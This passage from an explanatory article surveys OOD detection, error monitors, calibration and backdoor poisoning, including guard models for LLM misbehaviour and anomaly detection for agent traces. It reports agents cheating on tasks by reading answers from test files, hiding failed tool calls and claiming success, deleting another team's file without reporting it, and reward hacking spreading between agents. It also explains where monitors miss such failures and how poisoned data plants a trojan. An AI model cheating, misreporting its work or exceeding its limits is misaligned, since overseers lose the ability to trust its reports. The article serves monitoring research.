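Here Ω(x) is the correct answer for the input x. Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope, and a perfect error monitor would reject exactly those inputs. The scope is specific to each model. If engineers retrain the network on the same data, it will get different inputs right, so its error monitor should reject different inputs, whereas a perfect OOD detector would reject the same ones as before.

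It is also easier to tell whether an answer is wrong than whether an input is out-of-distribution. Guérin and colleagues brightened the CIFAR-10 test photographs in three steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%. After the first step, the photographs had clearly changed, but the classifier still got most of them right. Whether those photographs count as out-of-distribution depends on how much change someone chooses to allow, but each answer is still either right or wrong. New categories are the clearest case, because a classifier is always wrong about an object that is missing from its list of possible answers.

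### What a perfect OOD detector misses

Guérin and colleagues tested how well OOD detection works as a substitute for error detection. They used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, which is similar but has 100 categories, and the SVHN house numbers. They paired each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three contained new categories, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated versions of the familiar images, and three contained adversarial examples. They tested the resulting 27 OOD datasets on two networks, for a total of 54 scenarios.

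The researchers knew which images were unfamiliar, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's errors it rejected. In the 18 scenarios with new categories, it rejected a median of less than 93% of the errors. The errors it missed were familiar images that the network had misclassified. In scenarios with changed conditions or adversarial examples, it caught a smaller share of the errors and also rejected many images that the network had classified correctly.

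These shares depend on how many unfamiliar inputs arrive and how well the model handles them. Suppose a classifier receives 1,000 familiar inputs and misclassifies 50 of them, and also receives 500 unfamiliar inputs. A perfect OOD detector flags all 500 unfamiliar inputs and none of the familiar ones.

| | Model gets all unfamiliar inputs wrong | Model gets 80% of unfamiliar inputs right |
|---|---|---|
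| Errors on familiar inputs | 50 | 50 |
| Errors on unfamiliar inputs | 500 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 500 of 550 (91%) | 100 of 150 (67%) |
| Good answers rejected | 0 | 400 |

The detector behaves identically in both columns, with an AUROC of 1 for detecting OOD inputs. But with the better model, it catches a smaller share of the errors, and 80% of its alarms are for correct answers.

The share of errors caught also falls when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If only 50 arrive and the model gets all of them wrong, the detector catches 50 of 100 errors. An operator whose traffic is mostly familiar should therefore expect the detector to catch a smaller share of errors than it would in a test with many unfamiliar images.

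### Choosing a monitor for errors

Guérin and colleagues then compared six real monitors. The first used the maximum softmax probability and the second used the energy score. The next two each combined one of these scores with ReAct, which clips unusually high activations. The fifth used the Mahalanobis distance. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, finds the smallest boxes that contain the features of the training data and rejects any input whose features fall outside them.

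The ranking of the monitors depended on the goal. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead on unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when the goal was to catch errors. An operator who picks a monitor from a table of OOD results may therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors. The comparison is limited because, for the five monitors that needed a threshold, the researchers used the threshold that best balanced detection rate and precision on the test data. An operator without labels could not find that threshold.

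The difference between the two goals also affects the choice of reference data. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, and many of these were outliers that enlarged the boxes of Outside-the-Box. Leaving misclassified images out of the reference data raised the share of errors caught by a simple version of the monitor from 75% to 77% on average, while its average precision stayed at 68%. The gain is small, but the change requires almost no extra work because the operator already has labels for the training data.

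### Harmful requests in ordinary language

Classifiers tend to make more errors as inputs move away from their training data. Harm is less clearly tied to novelty, since people can ask for help with a crime in plain, grammatical sentences. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) nevertheless argue in *Trust The Typical* that prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards must depart from normal language, and that a detector can therefore find them without training on harmful text.

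The detector, T3, uses about 40,000 harmless prompts from three public collections of instructions as its reference. Three language models turn each text into a vector, so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. T3 then computes four measures of how a new text's neighbourhood overlaps with those of the reference texts, such as whether the new text is among any reference text's nearest neighbours. It flags texts whose measures would be improbable for harmless prompts. The results below are for one of T3's two versions.

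| Source of harmful text | AUROC | Harmless prompts flagged when T3 catches 95% of harmful text |
|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive social media posts) | 0.994 | 2.0% |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive posts) | 0.991 | 3.5% |
| AdvBench (harmful requests) | 0.958 | 17.3% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.810 | 58.5% |
| MaliciousInstruct (harmful requests) | 0.759 | 68.0% |

T3 does best on the posts, but this is the easiest comparison because the posts differ from the harmless prompts in genre as well as content. Harmful requests are instructions, as the harmless prompts are, so genre helps less to tell them apart. On two of the three benchmarks, T3 had to flag more than half of the harmless prompts to catch 95% of the harmful requests. The specialised safety classifiers in the study also had trouble with these requests, and most did worse than T3 on AdvBench.

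T3 detected HILL attacks, which rewrite harmful requests as innocent questions from a student, with an AUROC of 0.98. It flagged 4.4% of harmless prompts when it caught 95% of the attacks. This result supports the idea behind T3 and shows that innocent wording doesn't always hide a harmful request. However, T3 may have flagged the attacks because their repeated student framing was unusual in the reference data.

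T3 could not separate safe replies from harmful ones on HH-RLHF, a dataset of paired replies in which people had marked the one they preferred. Ganguly and colleagues used the preferred replies as the safe reference and treated the rejected ones as harmful. T3 and every other method they tried had an AUROC near 0.5, which is chance level. The supposedly safe replies contained a lot of toxic text, including lists of profanities, and the two replies in a pair sometimes differed by a single word. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that T3 works only when the reference data represent safe use, and they suggest combining it with methods that reason about a request's intent.

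### Failures that a safety classifier has not seen

An OOD detector can also work alongside a guard model, a classifier trained on labelled examples to tell safe conversations from unsafe ones. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps to catch kinds of misbehaviour that the guard model has not seen. Commercial guard models have been trained on so many kinds that it is hard to find one that is new to them, so the researchers trained their own guard model on about 85,000 conversations that left out seven kinds of misbehaviour, then tested it on those seven.

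They used two OOD scores. One was the Mahalanobis distance, computed from the guard model's activations. The other was perplexity, which is high when a language model trained on safe conversations gives low probability to the words in a text. They added these to the guard model's own score:

S(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

The weight λ was the largest that did not lower the detection rate on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation. The threshold allowed false alarms on 1% of familiar safe conversations. The detection rates for a guard model built on Gemma 2 9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters, were as follows.

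| Kind of misbehaviour | Guard model alone | With both OOD scores |
|---|---|---|
| Complying with jailbreaks (prompts that bypass safeguards) | 46.3% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery | 49.9% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 89.7% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

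Feng and colleagues report that the average detection rate rose from 38.8% to 45.7%. Those averages include familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, which the monitor caught about 91% of the time either way. For the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, the average rose from 31.3% to 39.2%.

The improvement also depended on the set-up. With the larger Gemma 2 27B, adding both scores raised the reported average only from 40.4% to 40.8%, whereas adding the Mahalanobis distance alone raised it to 43.0%. With Gemma 2 9B and a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both scores gained less than two percentage points.

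The last three rows of the table are the most worrying for an operator whose model uses tools. In one test conversation, a user asks the assistant to add "buy groceries" to a to-do list. The function for adding tasks returns an error, but the assistant says it has added the task. Nearly every word of the exchange is ordinary, and perplexity is averaged over the whole conversation, so a few surprising words barely change it. The Mahalanobis distance alone did somewhat better on hidden tool use, but its detection rate was still only 8.5%.

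### Failures in what agents do

Agents are language models that carry out tasks in many steps. A detector can compare the record of an agent's messages and tool calls, called a trace, with traces of normal runs. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) describes a small network that does this in 32 milliseconds, fast enough to check an agent while it works. Its F1 score, which combines detection rate and precision, was 0.88 to 0.94. Language models acting as judges scored up to 0.95 but took 556 to 734 milliseconds.

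However, the Trajectory Guard benchmarks were synthetic, and good results on synthetic traces may not carry over to real ones. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites a classifier trained on 35,000 synthetic traces that raised false alarms on 66.7% of benign data. That classifier learned from labelled attacks, so its result is evidence about the risks of synthetic training data more than about anomaly detection.

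An agent's omissions are especially hard to detect. Many detectors look for changes in the shape of a run, such as an agent repeating the same steps in a loop. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that an omission barely changes this shape, because the rest of the run is still ordinary text and ordinary tool use. For example, an agent that skips a required identity check before issuing a refund can produce a trace much like that of a careful agent. Having another language model judge the run may not help. The paper cites a test in which five judge models, each given five different prompts, tried to detect false success, where an agent appears to have completed a task but has not. None exceeded an AUROC of 0.65 with any prompt.

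The detector in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* compares each step with a reference built only from successful runs. This reference shows more clearly what a complete run should contain, provided that the successful runs were actually good.

### When bad behaviour is normal

Agents often appear to succeed by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) reports a study of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, in which auditors examined every trace. When the instructions did not mention cheating, 37.1% of the runs that passed involved it. For example, some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the test system's files. An operator who used all the passing runs as reference data would have included these cheats as examples of normal behaviour.

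The same problem can arise outside cybersecurity. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The tracker reports the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes an agent that had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

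Cheating rates vary widely between models. Gray Swan found cheating in 0.8% of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% of runs by Google's Gemini 4 Neon. A Chinese financial news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives the two highest rates, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The estimates are rough (one model's rate of 4.1% has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%), but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than this uncertainty.

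Gray Swan did not test anomaly detectors, but the cheating rates it reported imply a limit on what they could catch. Suppose an operator uses unchecked runs of Gemini 3.8 Flash as reference data and sets the threshold to flag the most unusual 5%. If the model keeps behaving as it did in the test, where 62.8% of runs involved cheating, the detector will flag about 5% of runs. Even if every flagged run involved cheating, the detector would catch only about 8% of the cheating runs (5/62.8). It could easily do worse, because honest runs are in the minority and may look more unusual than the cheating ones.

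With GPT-6.2 Astra, the same threshold could in principle catch every case of cheating, because there are fewer cases than alarms, but at least 84% of the alarms would be false. This calculation assumes that the models cheat as often on the operator's own tasks as in Gray Swan's scenarios. A reference set of runs that someone had checked for honesty would avoid the limit, but building one requires the labelling that operators hoped anomaly detection would make unnecessary.

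Bad behaviour can also become normal after monitoring has begun. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents that could see one another's work. In the first round, when the shared record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated, compared with 94% of agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted. A detector with a fixed reference set from before the cheating spread might flag the change. If the operator regularly replaced the reference data with recent runs, the detector would gradually start to classify the cheat as normal.

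One way round this is to compare groups of runs. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that splits each run into single actions, summarises them and places similar actions close together on a map. The tool then highlights regions where one group, such as the runs of one model, has more actions than another, and a person decides whether those actions are suspicious. This can reveal a common cheat if another group seldom uses it, but not if all the groups use it equally often.

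The person's judgement matters because the action may look innocent by itself. In one case, the action was a command that lists past changes to a program's code. The language model Claude Opus 4.6 called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after the researchers gave it a report describing the problem.

### Where novelty is still a useful warning

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge monitors by the errors they catch, since test datasets are labelled and errors are easy to count. This is a sound rule for comparing monitors, but systems in use still need OOD detection because labels are often missing there. A monitor that catches known errors may also miss new kinds of error. Guérin and colleagues recommend including unfamiliar inputs in tests of error detection.

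Novelty can also justify caution before anyone knows whether the model is wrong. In the worked example with the better model, the detector rejected 400 good answers, but the operator could not have known they were good without checking them. If a person reviews every rejected case, catching the 100 errors takes 500 reviews, or five per error. That is probably worthwhile if the error is a missed bleed in a brain scan, but probably not if it is a poor film recommendation.

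Training guard models on more kinds of failure helps them catch some new kinds, but operators cannot rely on it to make OOD detection unnecessary. Feng and colleagues trained guard models on six of their seven kinds of misbehaviour and tested them on the seventh. For comparison, they trained separate guard models with one extra kind each and counted a conversation as caught if any of them flagged it. Training on all the other kinds together raised the detection rate for scheming from 58.4% to 81.6%. For insecure code the rate rose only from 0.4% to 1.9%, and for jailbreaks it fell from 68.6% to 61.2%.

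Making the guard model larger was also a poor substitute for adding OOD scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter guard model with both OOD scores had a slightly higher average detection rate (36.7%) than a 32-billion-parameter model with none (36.0%).

Anomaly detection also raises false alarms on harmless inputs that are unfamiliar. Feng and colleagues translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili, which the training data did not cover. The guard model alone flagged none of them, but with the Mahalanobis distance added it flagged 98.4%. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the reference data, the figure fell to 7.6%, and the average detection rate for misbehaviour did not change.

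An operator can therefore remove many false alarms with little effort by adding a new kind of traffic to the reference data, but someone has to check first that the traffic is harmless. If the operator adds whatever raises frequent alarms just to silence them, a cheat that has spread among agents will enter the reference data as easily as Swahili did.

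## What anomaly detection does to a model's calibration

Engineers can improve an anomaly detector by training the classifier it monitors to be unsure about unusual inputs, which makes the classifier's confidence a better anomaly score. But other people may rely on the same confidence. For example, a hospital might let radiologists skip the scans on which a classifier is 99% sure, which is safe only if about 99 in 100 of those answers are right.

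### Measuring calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. With C for the confidence, Ŷ for the model's answer and Y for the right answer, this means

P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) = c for every confidence c

The root mean square (RMS) calibration error measures how far a model falls short of this:

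√( E_C[ (P(Y = Ŷ | C = c) − c)² ] )

Here E_C is the average over the confidences that the model reports. Few inputs get exactly the same confidence, so Hendrycks and colleagues estimate the error by sorting the answers by confidence and dividing them into bins B₁, B₂, … of about 100 answers each. In each bin, they compare the share of right answers, acc(Bᵢ), with the average confidence, conf(Bᵢ). For n answers in total, the estimate is

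√( Σᵢ (|Bᵢ|/n) · (acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ))² )

Many papers instead report the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the absolute gaps without squaring them. Suppose a model gives half its answers with 0.9 confidence and gets 80% of them right, and gives the other half with 0.6 confidence and gets 60% right. Its ECE is 0.05 and its RMS error is 0.07, because squaring gives more weight to large gaps.

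The usual way to repair poor calibration is temperature scaling, which Hendrycks and colleagues credit to a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. It divides every logit by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)/T) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)/T)

For the logits 4, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the top class a probability of 0.94, and a temperature of 2 gives it 0.74. Changing the temperature doesn't change which class is on top, so accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the temperature that gives the highest probability to the right answers on labelled examples held back from training.

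### Why unfamiliar inputs break calibration

The held-back examples normally come from the familiar data, so the calibration holds only for inputs like them. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on familiar inputs and then starts to receive inputs from categories it does not know. It gets all of these wrong. Of the inputs to which it gives confidence c, the share it gets right is now

P(correct | C = c) = c × P(familiar | C = c)

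For example, a classifier might assign a confidence of 0.9 to 1,000 inputs, 200 of which are unfamiliar. If it gets 720 of the 800 familiar inputs right and none of the unfamiliar ones, its accuracy on all 1,000 is 72%, although the model has not changed.

A higher temperature could lower the 0.9 confidence to 0.72, but the classifier would then be underconfident whenever all the inputs were familiar. The right temperature depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar, which the operator seldom knows. With ten classes, softmax also always gives the top class a probability of at least 0.1, even for random noise.

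The damage would be small if classifiers were naturally unsure about unfamiliar inputs, but good calibration on familiar data does not make them so. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, illustrate this with two classes whose readings follow bell curves. Suppose that class A is centred on −1 and class B on 1, that both have a standard deviation of 1, and that they are equally common. The best possible classifier then gives class B the probability

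P(B | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2x))

This classifier is perfectly calibrated. It gives class B a probability of 0.88 at x = 1, the centre of that class. At x = 5, a reading that almost never occurs in either class, it gives class B a probability of 0.99995. Its confidence rises as a reading moves away from the boundary between the classes, however unusual the reading is.

### Training on outliers

One remedy is to show the classifier some outliers during training and penalise it for being confident about them. *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) uses a penalty that grows as the classifier's probabilities on these outliers move away from an even spread over the classes.

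Lee and colleagues' results depended heavily on the choice of outliers. They trained one CIFAR-10 classifier with images of house numbers as the outliers. At a 5% false alarm rate, its detection rate for house numbers rose from 13.7% to 99.8%, but for photographs of scenes it fell from 14.0% to 10.5%. In a toy problem with two-dimensional data, training with 100 outliers scattered over a large area left the classifier overconfident near the normal data, while using 100 outliers from a smaller area around the normal data made it unsure everywhere outside that data. They therefore trained a second network to generate outliers close to the normal data.

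Hendrycks and colleagues found that a large and varied collection of real examples works better than generated ones. Their method, outlier exposure, minimises

E_in[ −log p(y | x) ] + λ · E_out[ −(1/K) Σᵢ log p(i | x′) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss on familiar inputs x with labels y. The second is lowest when the classifier gives each of its K classes the same probability for an outlier x′. With ten classes, the second term is 2.30 for an even spread and 4.15 when one class has a probability of 0.91 and the others have 0.01 each. The weight λ was 0.5 for images and 1 for text.

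For classifiers of small images, the researchers took outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection gathered from the web, and removed the images that also appear in CIFAR. For larger images they used ImageNet images outside the standard 1,000 classes, and for text they used Wikipedia articles. They fine-tuned ordinary classifiers on these outliers and tested them on anomalies from other collections, using maximum softmax probability as the score.

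| Familiar data | False alarms at 95% detection, before | After | AUROC, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6.3% | 0.1% | 0.980 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 0.893 | 0.978 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 0.731 | 0.879 |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 kinds of object) | 66.3% | 14.0% | 0.649 | 0.922 |
| Places365 (365 kinds of scene) | 63.5% | 28.2% | 0.665 | 0.906 |

The method also improved text classifiers. For one that sorts newsgroup posts by topic, the false alarm rate when catching 90% of anomalies fell from 42.4% to 4.9%. A version for generative models raised PixelCNN++'s AUROC on house numbers from 0.158 to 0.758, although catching 95% of the house numbers still meant flagging 86.9% of normal images.

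The averages hide a failure on anomalies that resemble the training data. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested the Places365 classifier on 69 kinds of scene missing from its training data, it had a false alarm rate of 87.3% before outlier exposure and 87.5% after. The outliers used in training also had to be varied. CIFAR-10 images hardly helped a CIFAR-100 classifier, and familiar images with added noise did not help because the classifier learned to recognise the noise. Quantity mattered less, since 50,000 of the tiny images worked almost as well as the full collection.

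*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) retested outlier exposure on a newer benchmark, with thresholds set to accept 95% of normal images. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure reduced the share of close anomalies accepted as normal from 48.2% to 19.8%, and the share of distant ones from 31.7% to 13.1%. For a classifier of 200 ImageNet classes, the shares barely changed, from 54.8% to 52.6% for close anomalies and from 35.4% to 35.2% for distant ones. The AUROC for distant anomalies worsened from 0.901 to 0.882.

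The large gain on CIFAR-10 may be partly because the outliers resembled some of the test anomalies. The outliers were Tiny ImageNet pictures, and the close anomalies included other categories from the same collection. The CIFAR-100 results fit this explanation. There, outlier exposure cut the share of close anomalies accepted from 54.8% to 30.7%, but the share of distant ones only from 58.7% to 54.8%, although distant anomalies are usually easier to detect.

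Wan and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the way outlier exposure trains the classifier to spread probability evenly across classes when it sees an outlier. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and training the classifier to treat truck and cat as equally likely erases that information. Their method instead trains the classifier towards a softened version of its own predictions. On the ImageNet classes, this slightly lowered the shares of anomalies accepted, to 50.8% and 33.1%.

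### Calibration on mixed inputs

Hendrycks and colleagues also measured how outlier exposure affects calibration. Half of their test inputs were familiar and half were OOD, and they counted every answer to an OOD input as wrong. They used held-back familiar examples to fit a temperature to each classifier, including those without outlier exposure. They also tried rescaling the confidence p to (p − 1/K)/(1 − 1/K), which removes the softmax floor so that confidence can reach zero. The table gives the RMS calibration errors in percentage points.

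| Familiar data | Temperature scaling only | With outlier exposure | With outlier exposure and rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 22.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 19.4 | 9.3 | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.0 | 6.9 | 6.9 |

Rescaling helped most on the two datasets with ten classes, where the floor is 10%. With the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, the floor is only 0.5%, so rescaling had little to remove. Rescaling helped much less without outlier exposure, lowering the CIFAR-10 error only from 19.4 to 17.8.

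These gains are for a stream in which half the inputs are unfamiliar, and they can hide a loss on the familiar half. Suppose a classifier gets 95% of familiar inputs right and gives each of them a confidence of 0.95. An equal number of OOD inputs arrive, and it gets them all wrong with a confidence of 0.80. The RMS calibration error is

√(½ × 0² + ½ × 0.80²) = 0.57

Outlier exposure then lowers the confidence to 0.85 on familiar inputs and 0.20 on OOD inputs, without changing any answers. The error falls to

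√(½ × 0.10² + ½ × 0.20²) = 0.16

On familiar inputs alone, however, the calibration error has risen from 0 to 0.10, because the classifier is still right 95% of the time but its confidence has dropped to 0.85.

Whether this is a good exchange depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. If their share is π, the error is 0.80√π before the training and √(0.01 + 0.03π) after it. The two are equal when π is about 1.6%. Below that, the training makes overall calibration worse, and many deployed models may well be below it most of the time.

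An operator can refit the temperature on familiar data after the training, as Hendrycks and colleagues did. In the example, this could bring confidence on familiar inputs back to 0.95, but it would also raise confidence on OOD inputs above 0.20. Hendrycks and colleagues report calibration error only for the mixture, so their results don't show how calibration on familiar inputs changed.

Calibration error can also fall because a model has become less accurate. *Understanding and Mitigating Under-Confidence in GNNs from the Final Layer* (2025) examines networks that classify items by their links to other items and tend to be underconfident. It found that their calibration appeared to improve on unfamiliar data, but mainly because their accuracy had dropped towards their low confidence. Operators should therefore look at accuracy and calibration together.

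### Telling right answers from wrong ones

A model's confidence scores can be calibrated and still be useless for finding its errors. If a classifier is right 95% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.95, its calibration error is zero. But its wrong answers have the same confidence as its right ones, so the AUROC for telling them apart is 0.5. Telling right answers from wrong ones is called misclassification detection or failure prediction, and it matters to operators who want to send doubtful answers to a person.

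Popular calibration methods often make misclassification detection worse. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) tested several on a CIFAR-10 classifier whose confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.908. Label smoothing, which trains a model to assign slightly less than full probability to the right label, lowered this to 0.819. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, lowered it to 0.869. Focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the model already finds easy, left it almost unchanged at 0.907.

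Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same problem with anomaly detection methods. The table shows the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers on familiar images, for classifiers of the same type.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, maximum softmax probability | 0.901 | 0.849 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.900 | 0.838 |
| LogitNorm (training that limits the effect of large logits) | 0.888 | 0.796 |
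| Largest logit | 0.850 | 0.777 |
| Energy score | 0.847 | 0.768 |
| ReAct | 0.799 | 0.749 |

Outlier exposure did the least damage. It lowered the AUROC every time across three types of network and two datasets, but never by more than 2.2 percentage points. The ReAct result seems to contradict Guérin and colleagues, who found that ReAct helped to catch errors. However, their tests included errors on unfamiliar inputs, which Zhu and colleagues left out.

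The energy score and the largest logit did more damage, but an operator can easily avoid it because these scores leave the model unchanged. A monitor can use energy to look for anomalies and softmax confidence to look for errors. Outlier exposure changes the model itself, so an operator who wants the original confidences has to keep running the original model as well.

Zhu and colleagues trace the conflict to a difference between the best rules for the two tasks. To catch errors, a monitor should reject an input x when the probability of its most likely class is too low:

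max P(y | x) < 1 − c

The penalty for rejecting an input is c, and the penalty for accepting an error is 1. To catch anomalies, the model should instead reject x when the ratio q(x)/p(x) is too high, where q describes the other source and p the normal one.

The two bell curves centred on −1 and 1 show how much these rules can differ. A reading of 0 is equally likely to belong to either class, so an error monitor should flag it first. But the curves overlap so much that readings near 0 are the most common, so an anomaly detector should flag them last if anomalies are spread evenly. A reading of 5 is rarer and easier to classify, so the anomaly detector should flag it before a reading of 0, and the error monitor should flag it after.

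Training for either goal can therefore reduce the differences in confidence that the other depends on. Outlier exposure trains a classifier to separate normal inputs from outliers, which does not require separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Label smoothing lowers confidence on easy and hard examples alike, which removes some of the information about which examples are hard.

In *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023) replied to Zhu and colleagues that proper calibration can help to find errors. They argue that many methods overcorrect for overconfidence and leave the model underconfident. ECE does not show this because it ignores whether the gap between confidence and accuracy is positive or negative. When Ao and colleagues kept the sign of the gap, they found that an ImageNet model, a Swin Transformer, was underconfident on 86% of its classes before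 any calibration.

Ao and colleagues proposed giving each class its own temperature, lower for classes on which the model is underconfident. They compared this with other methods on a Tiny ImageNet classifier by removing the least certain answers, as if sending them to experts, and measuring accuracy on the rest. Only their method and ordinary temperature scaling did better than the uncalibrated model. The model trained with label smoothing had the highest accuracy at first but fell behind after they removed 5% of the answers.

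The two groups therefore agree about label smoothing and differ mainly about temperature scaling. Zhu and colleagues found that temperature scaling barely helped. In one of their tests, it lowered the AUROC for finding errors from 0.908 to about 0.89 when they fitted the temperature on held-back data, and raised it only to 0.909 when they fitted it on the test data itself. A small effect is expected because a single temperature changes the order of the confidences very little. Separate temperatures for different classes can change the order more, by lowering confidence on the classes where it is too high. The argument by Ao and colleagues is therefore plausible, but their comparison with other calibration methods used only one network and one dataset.

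*Uncertainty-Aware Post-Hoc Calibration* (2025) presents a later method that targets confident errors directly. It sorts predictions into probably right and probably wrong groups, then shifts the probably wrong ones towards an even spread over the classes. A strong shift leaves very few confident errors, but it raises the calibration error and lowers confidence in correct predictions that were sorted into the probably wrong group.

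Zhu and colleagues propose training the network to reach a "flat minimum", a setting of its weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. They report that this widens the gap in confidence between right and wrong answers and also helps with calibration and OOD detection. They also cite OpenMix, which uses outliers in training to improve misclassification detection, so the harm from outlier exposure seems to come from how it uses the outliers.

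### Accuracy under changed conditions

Outlier exposure can also make a model worse at its main task. Li and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 normally and another with outlier exposure, using Tiny ImageNet pictures as the outliers. The second network was better at detecting most collections of new categories, but no better on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that look very different from its training photographs.

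They then tested both networks on images of familiar categories under changed conditions. Some images came from two other photograph collections, and others were CIFAR-10 images with 15 kinds of damage, such as blur, fog and snow. Outlier exposure cut accuracy on these images by over 10%. The training must have changed which class scored highest, because lower confidence alone doesn't make an answer wrong if the correct class still has the highest score.

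The effect on ordinary familiar images is less certain. Li and colleagues report a significant loss of accuracy there too, but Wan and colleagues, who used the same type of network and outliers, measured only a small drop, from 95.1% to 94.6%. Hendrycks and colleagues found that fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 classifier with outliers raised its error rate from 5.16% to 5.27%. Using outliers from the start of training lowered the error rate to 4.26% and gave a false alarm rate of 6.2% at 95% detection, compared with 9.5% for fine-tuning.

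Li and colleagues conclude that operators have to choose between a model that keeps working when conditions change and one that flags the change. If a hospital wants its classifier to keep working on images from a new scanner, outlier exposure could do more harm than good, especially if the outliers resemble those images.

### The stated confidence of language models

Operators who can see only a language model's text can still ask it how sure it is of an answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this stated confidence in 15 leading models using the Brier score, the average of (c − o)², where c is the stated confidence and o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random with suitably low confidence.

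*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models are overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence therefore falls too little as questions get harder. This is awkward for monitoring because confidence is most misleading where errors are most common. In an extreme case from *Confidence Before Answering* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters answered only 13.8% of mathematics questions correctly and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.77.

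Part of the cause may be how companies train models to answer users. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites evidence that the reward models that score answers during this training often rate confident answers higher, whether or not they are right. The paper also finds that models are overconfident when they assess their own answers, and proposes a correction that needs no retraining.

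Training can make a model's stated confidence more reliable. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that reasoning models start with a narrow range of stated confidences, which limits what they can learn from rewards for good calibration. Teaching the models a wider, better calibrated range before applying those rewards improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and made their stated confidence more useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

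As with image classifiers, calibration learned on familiar data may not hold when the data changes. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics problems to state their confidence before and after reasoning. Their calibration also improved on two sets of science and general-knowledge questions, but clear errors remained. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested calibration methods across groups of languages and across subjects. When the languages changed, its main method had a calibration error of 0.08, versus 0.14 for the models' raw token probabilities. But a variant that was well calibrated on familiar data did worse than the raw probabilities on a different kind of mathematics problem.

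Models may contain better information about their errors. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that their activations contain a well-calibrated signal of accuracy, and that this signal is almost unrelated to the one behind their stated confidence. Adjusting the activations so that stated confidence matched the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error. A monitor with access to the activations could read the accuracy signal directly, but an operator would first have to test it on unfamiliar tasks. In *Confidence Before Answering*, probes that improved calibration on familiar tasks did not consistently improve it on unfamiliar programming and factual questions.

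## Why trojans triggered by ordinary-looking inputs escape detection

The unfamiliar inputs considered so far mostly arrive by accident. With a trojan, an attacker chooses in advance which inputs will make the model fail, and can choose ones that look ordinary.

### How poisoned data plant a trojan

Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021), in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, describe the usual method. The attacker slips some examples into the training data that contain the trigger and carry the label the attacker wants. Training then minimises the total loss L over the clean examples x and the poisoned examples x̃:

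Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f(x̃), ỹ)

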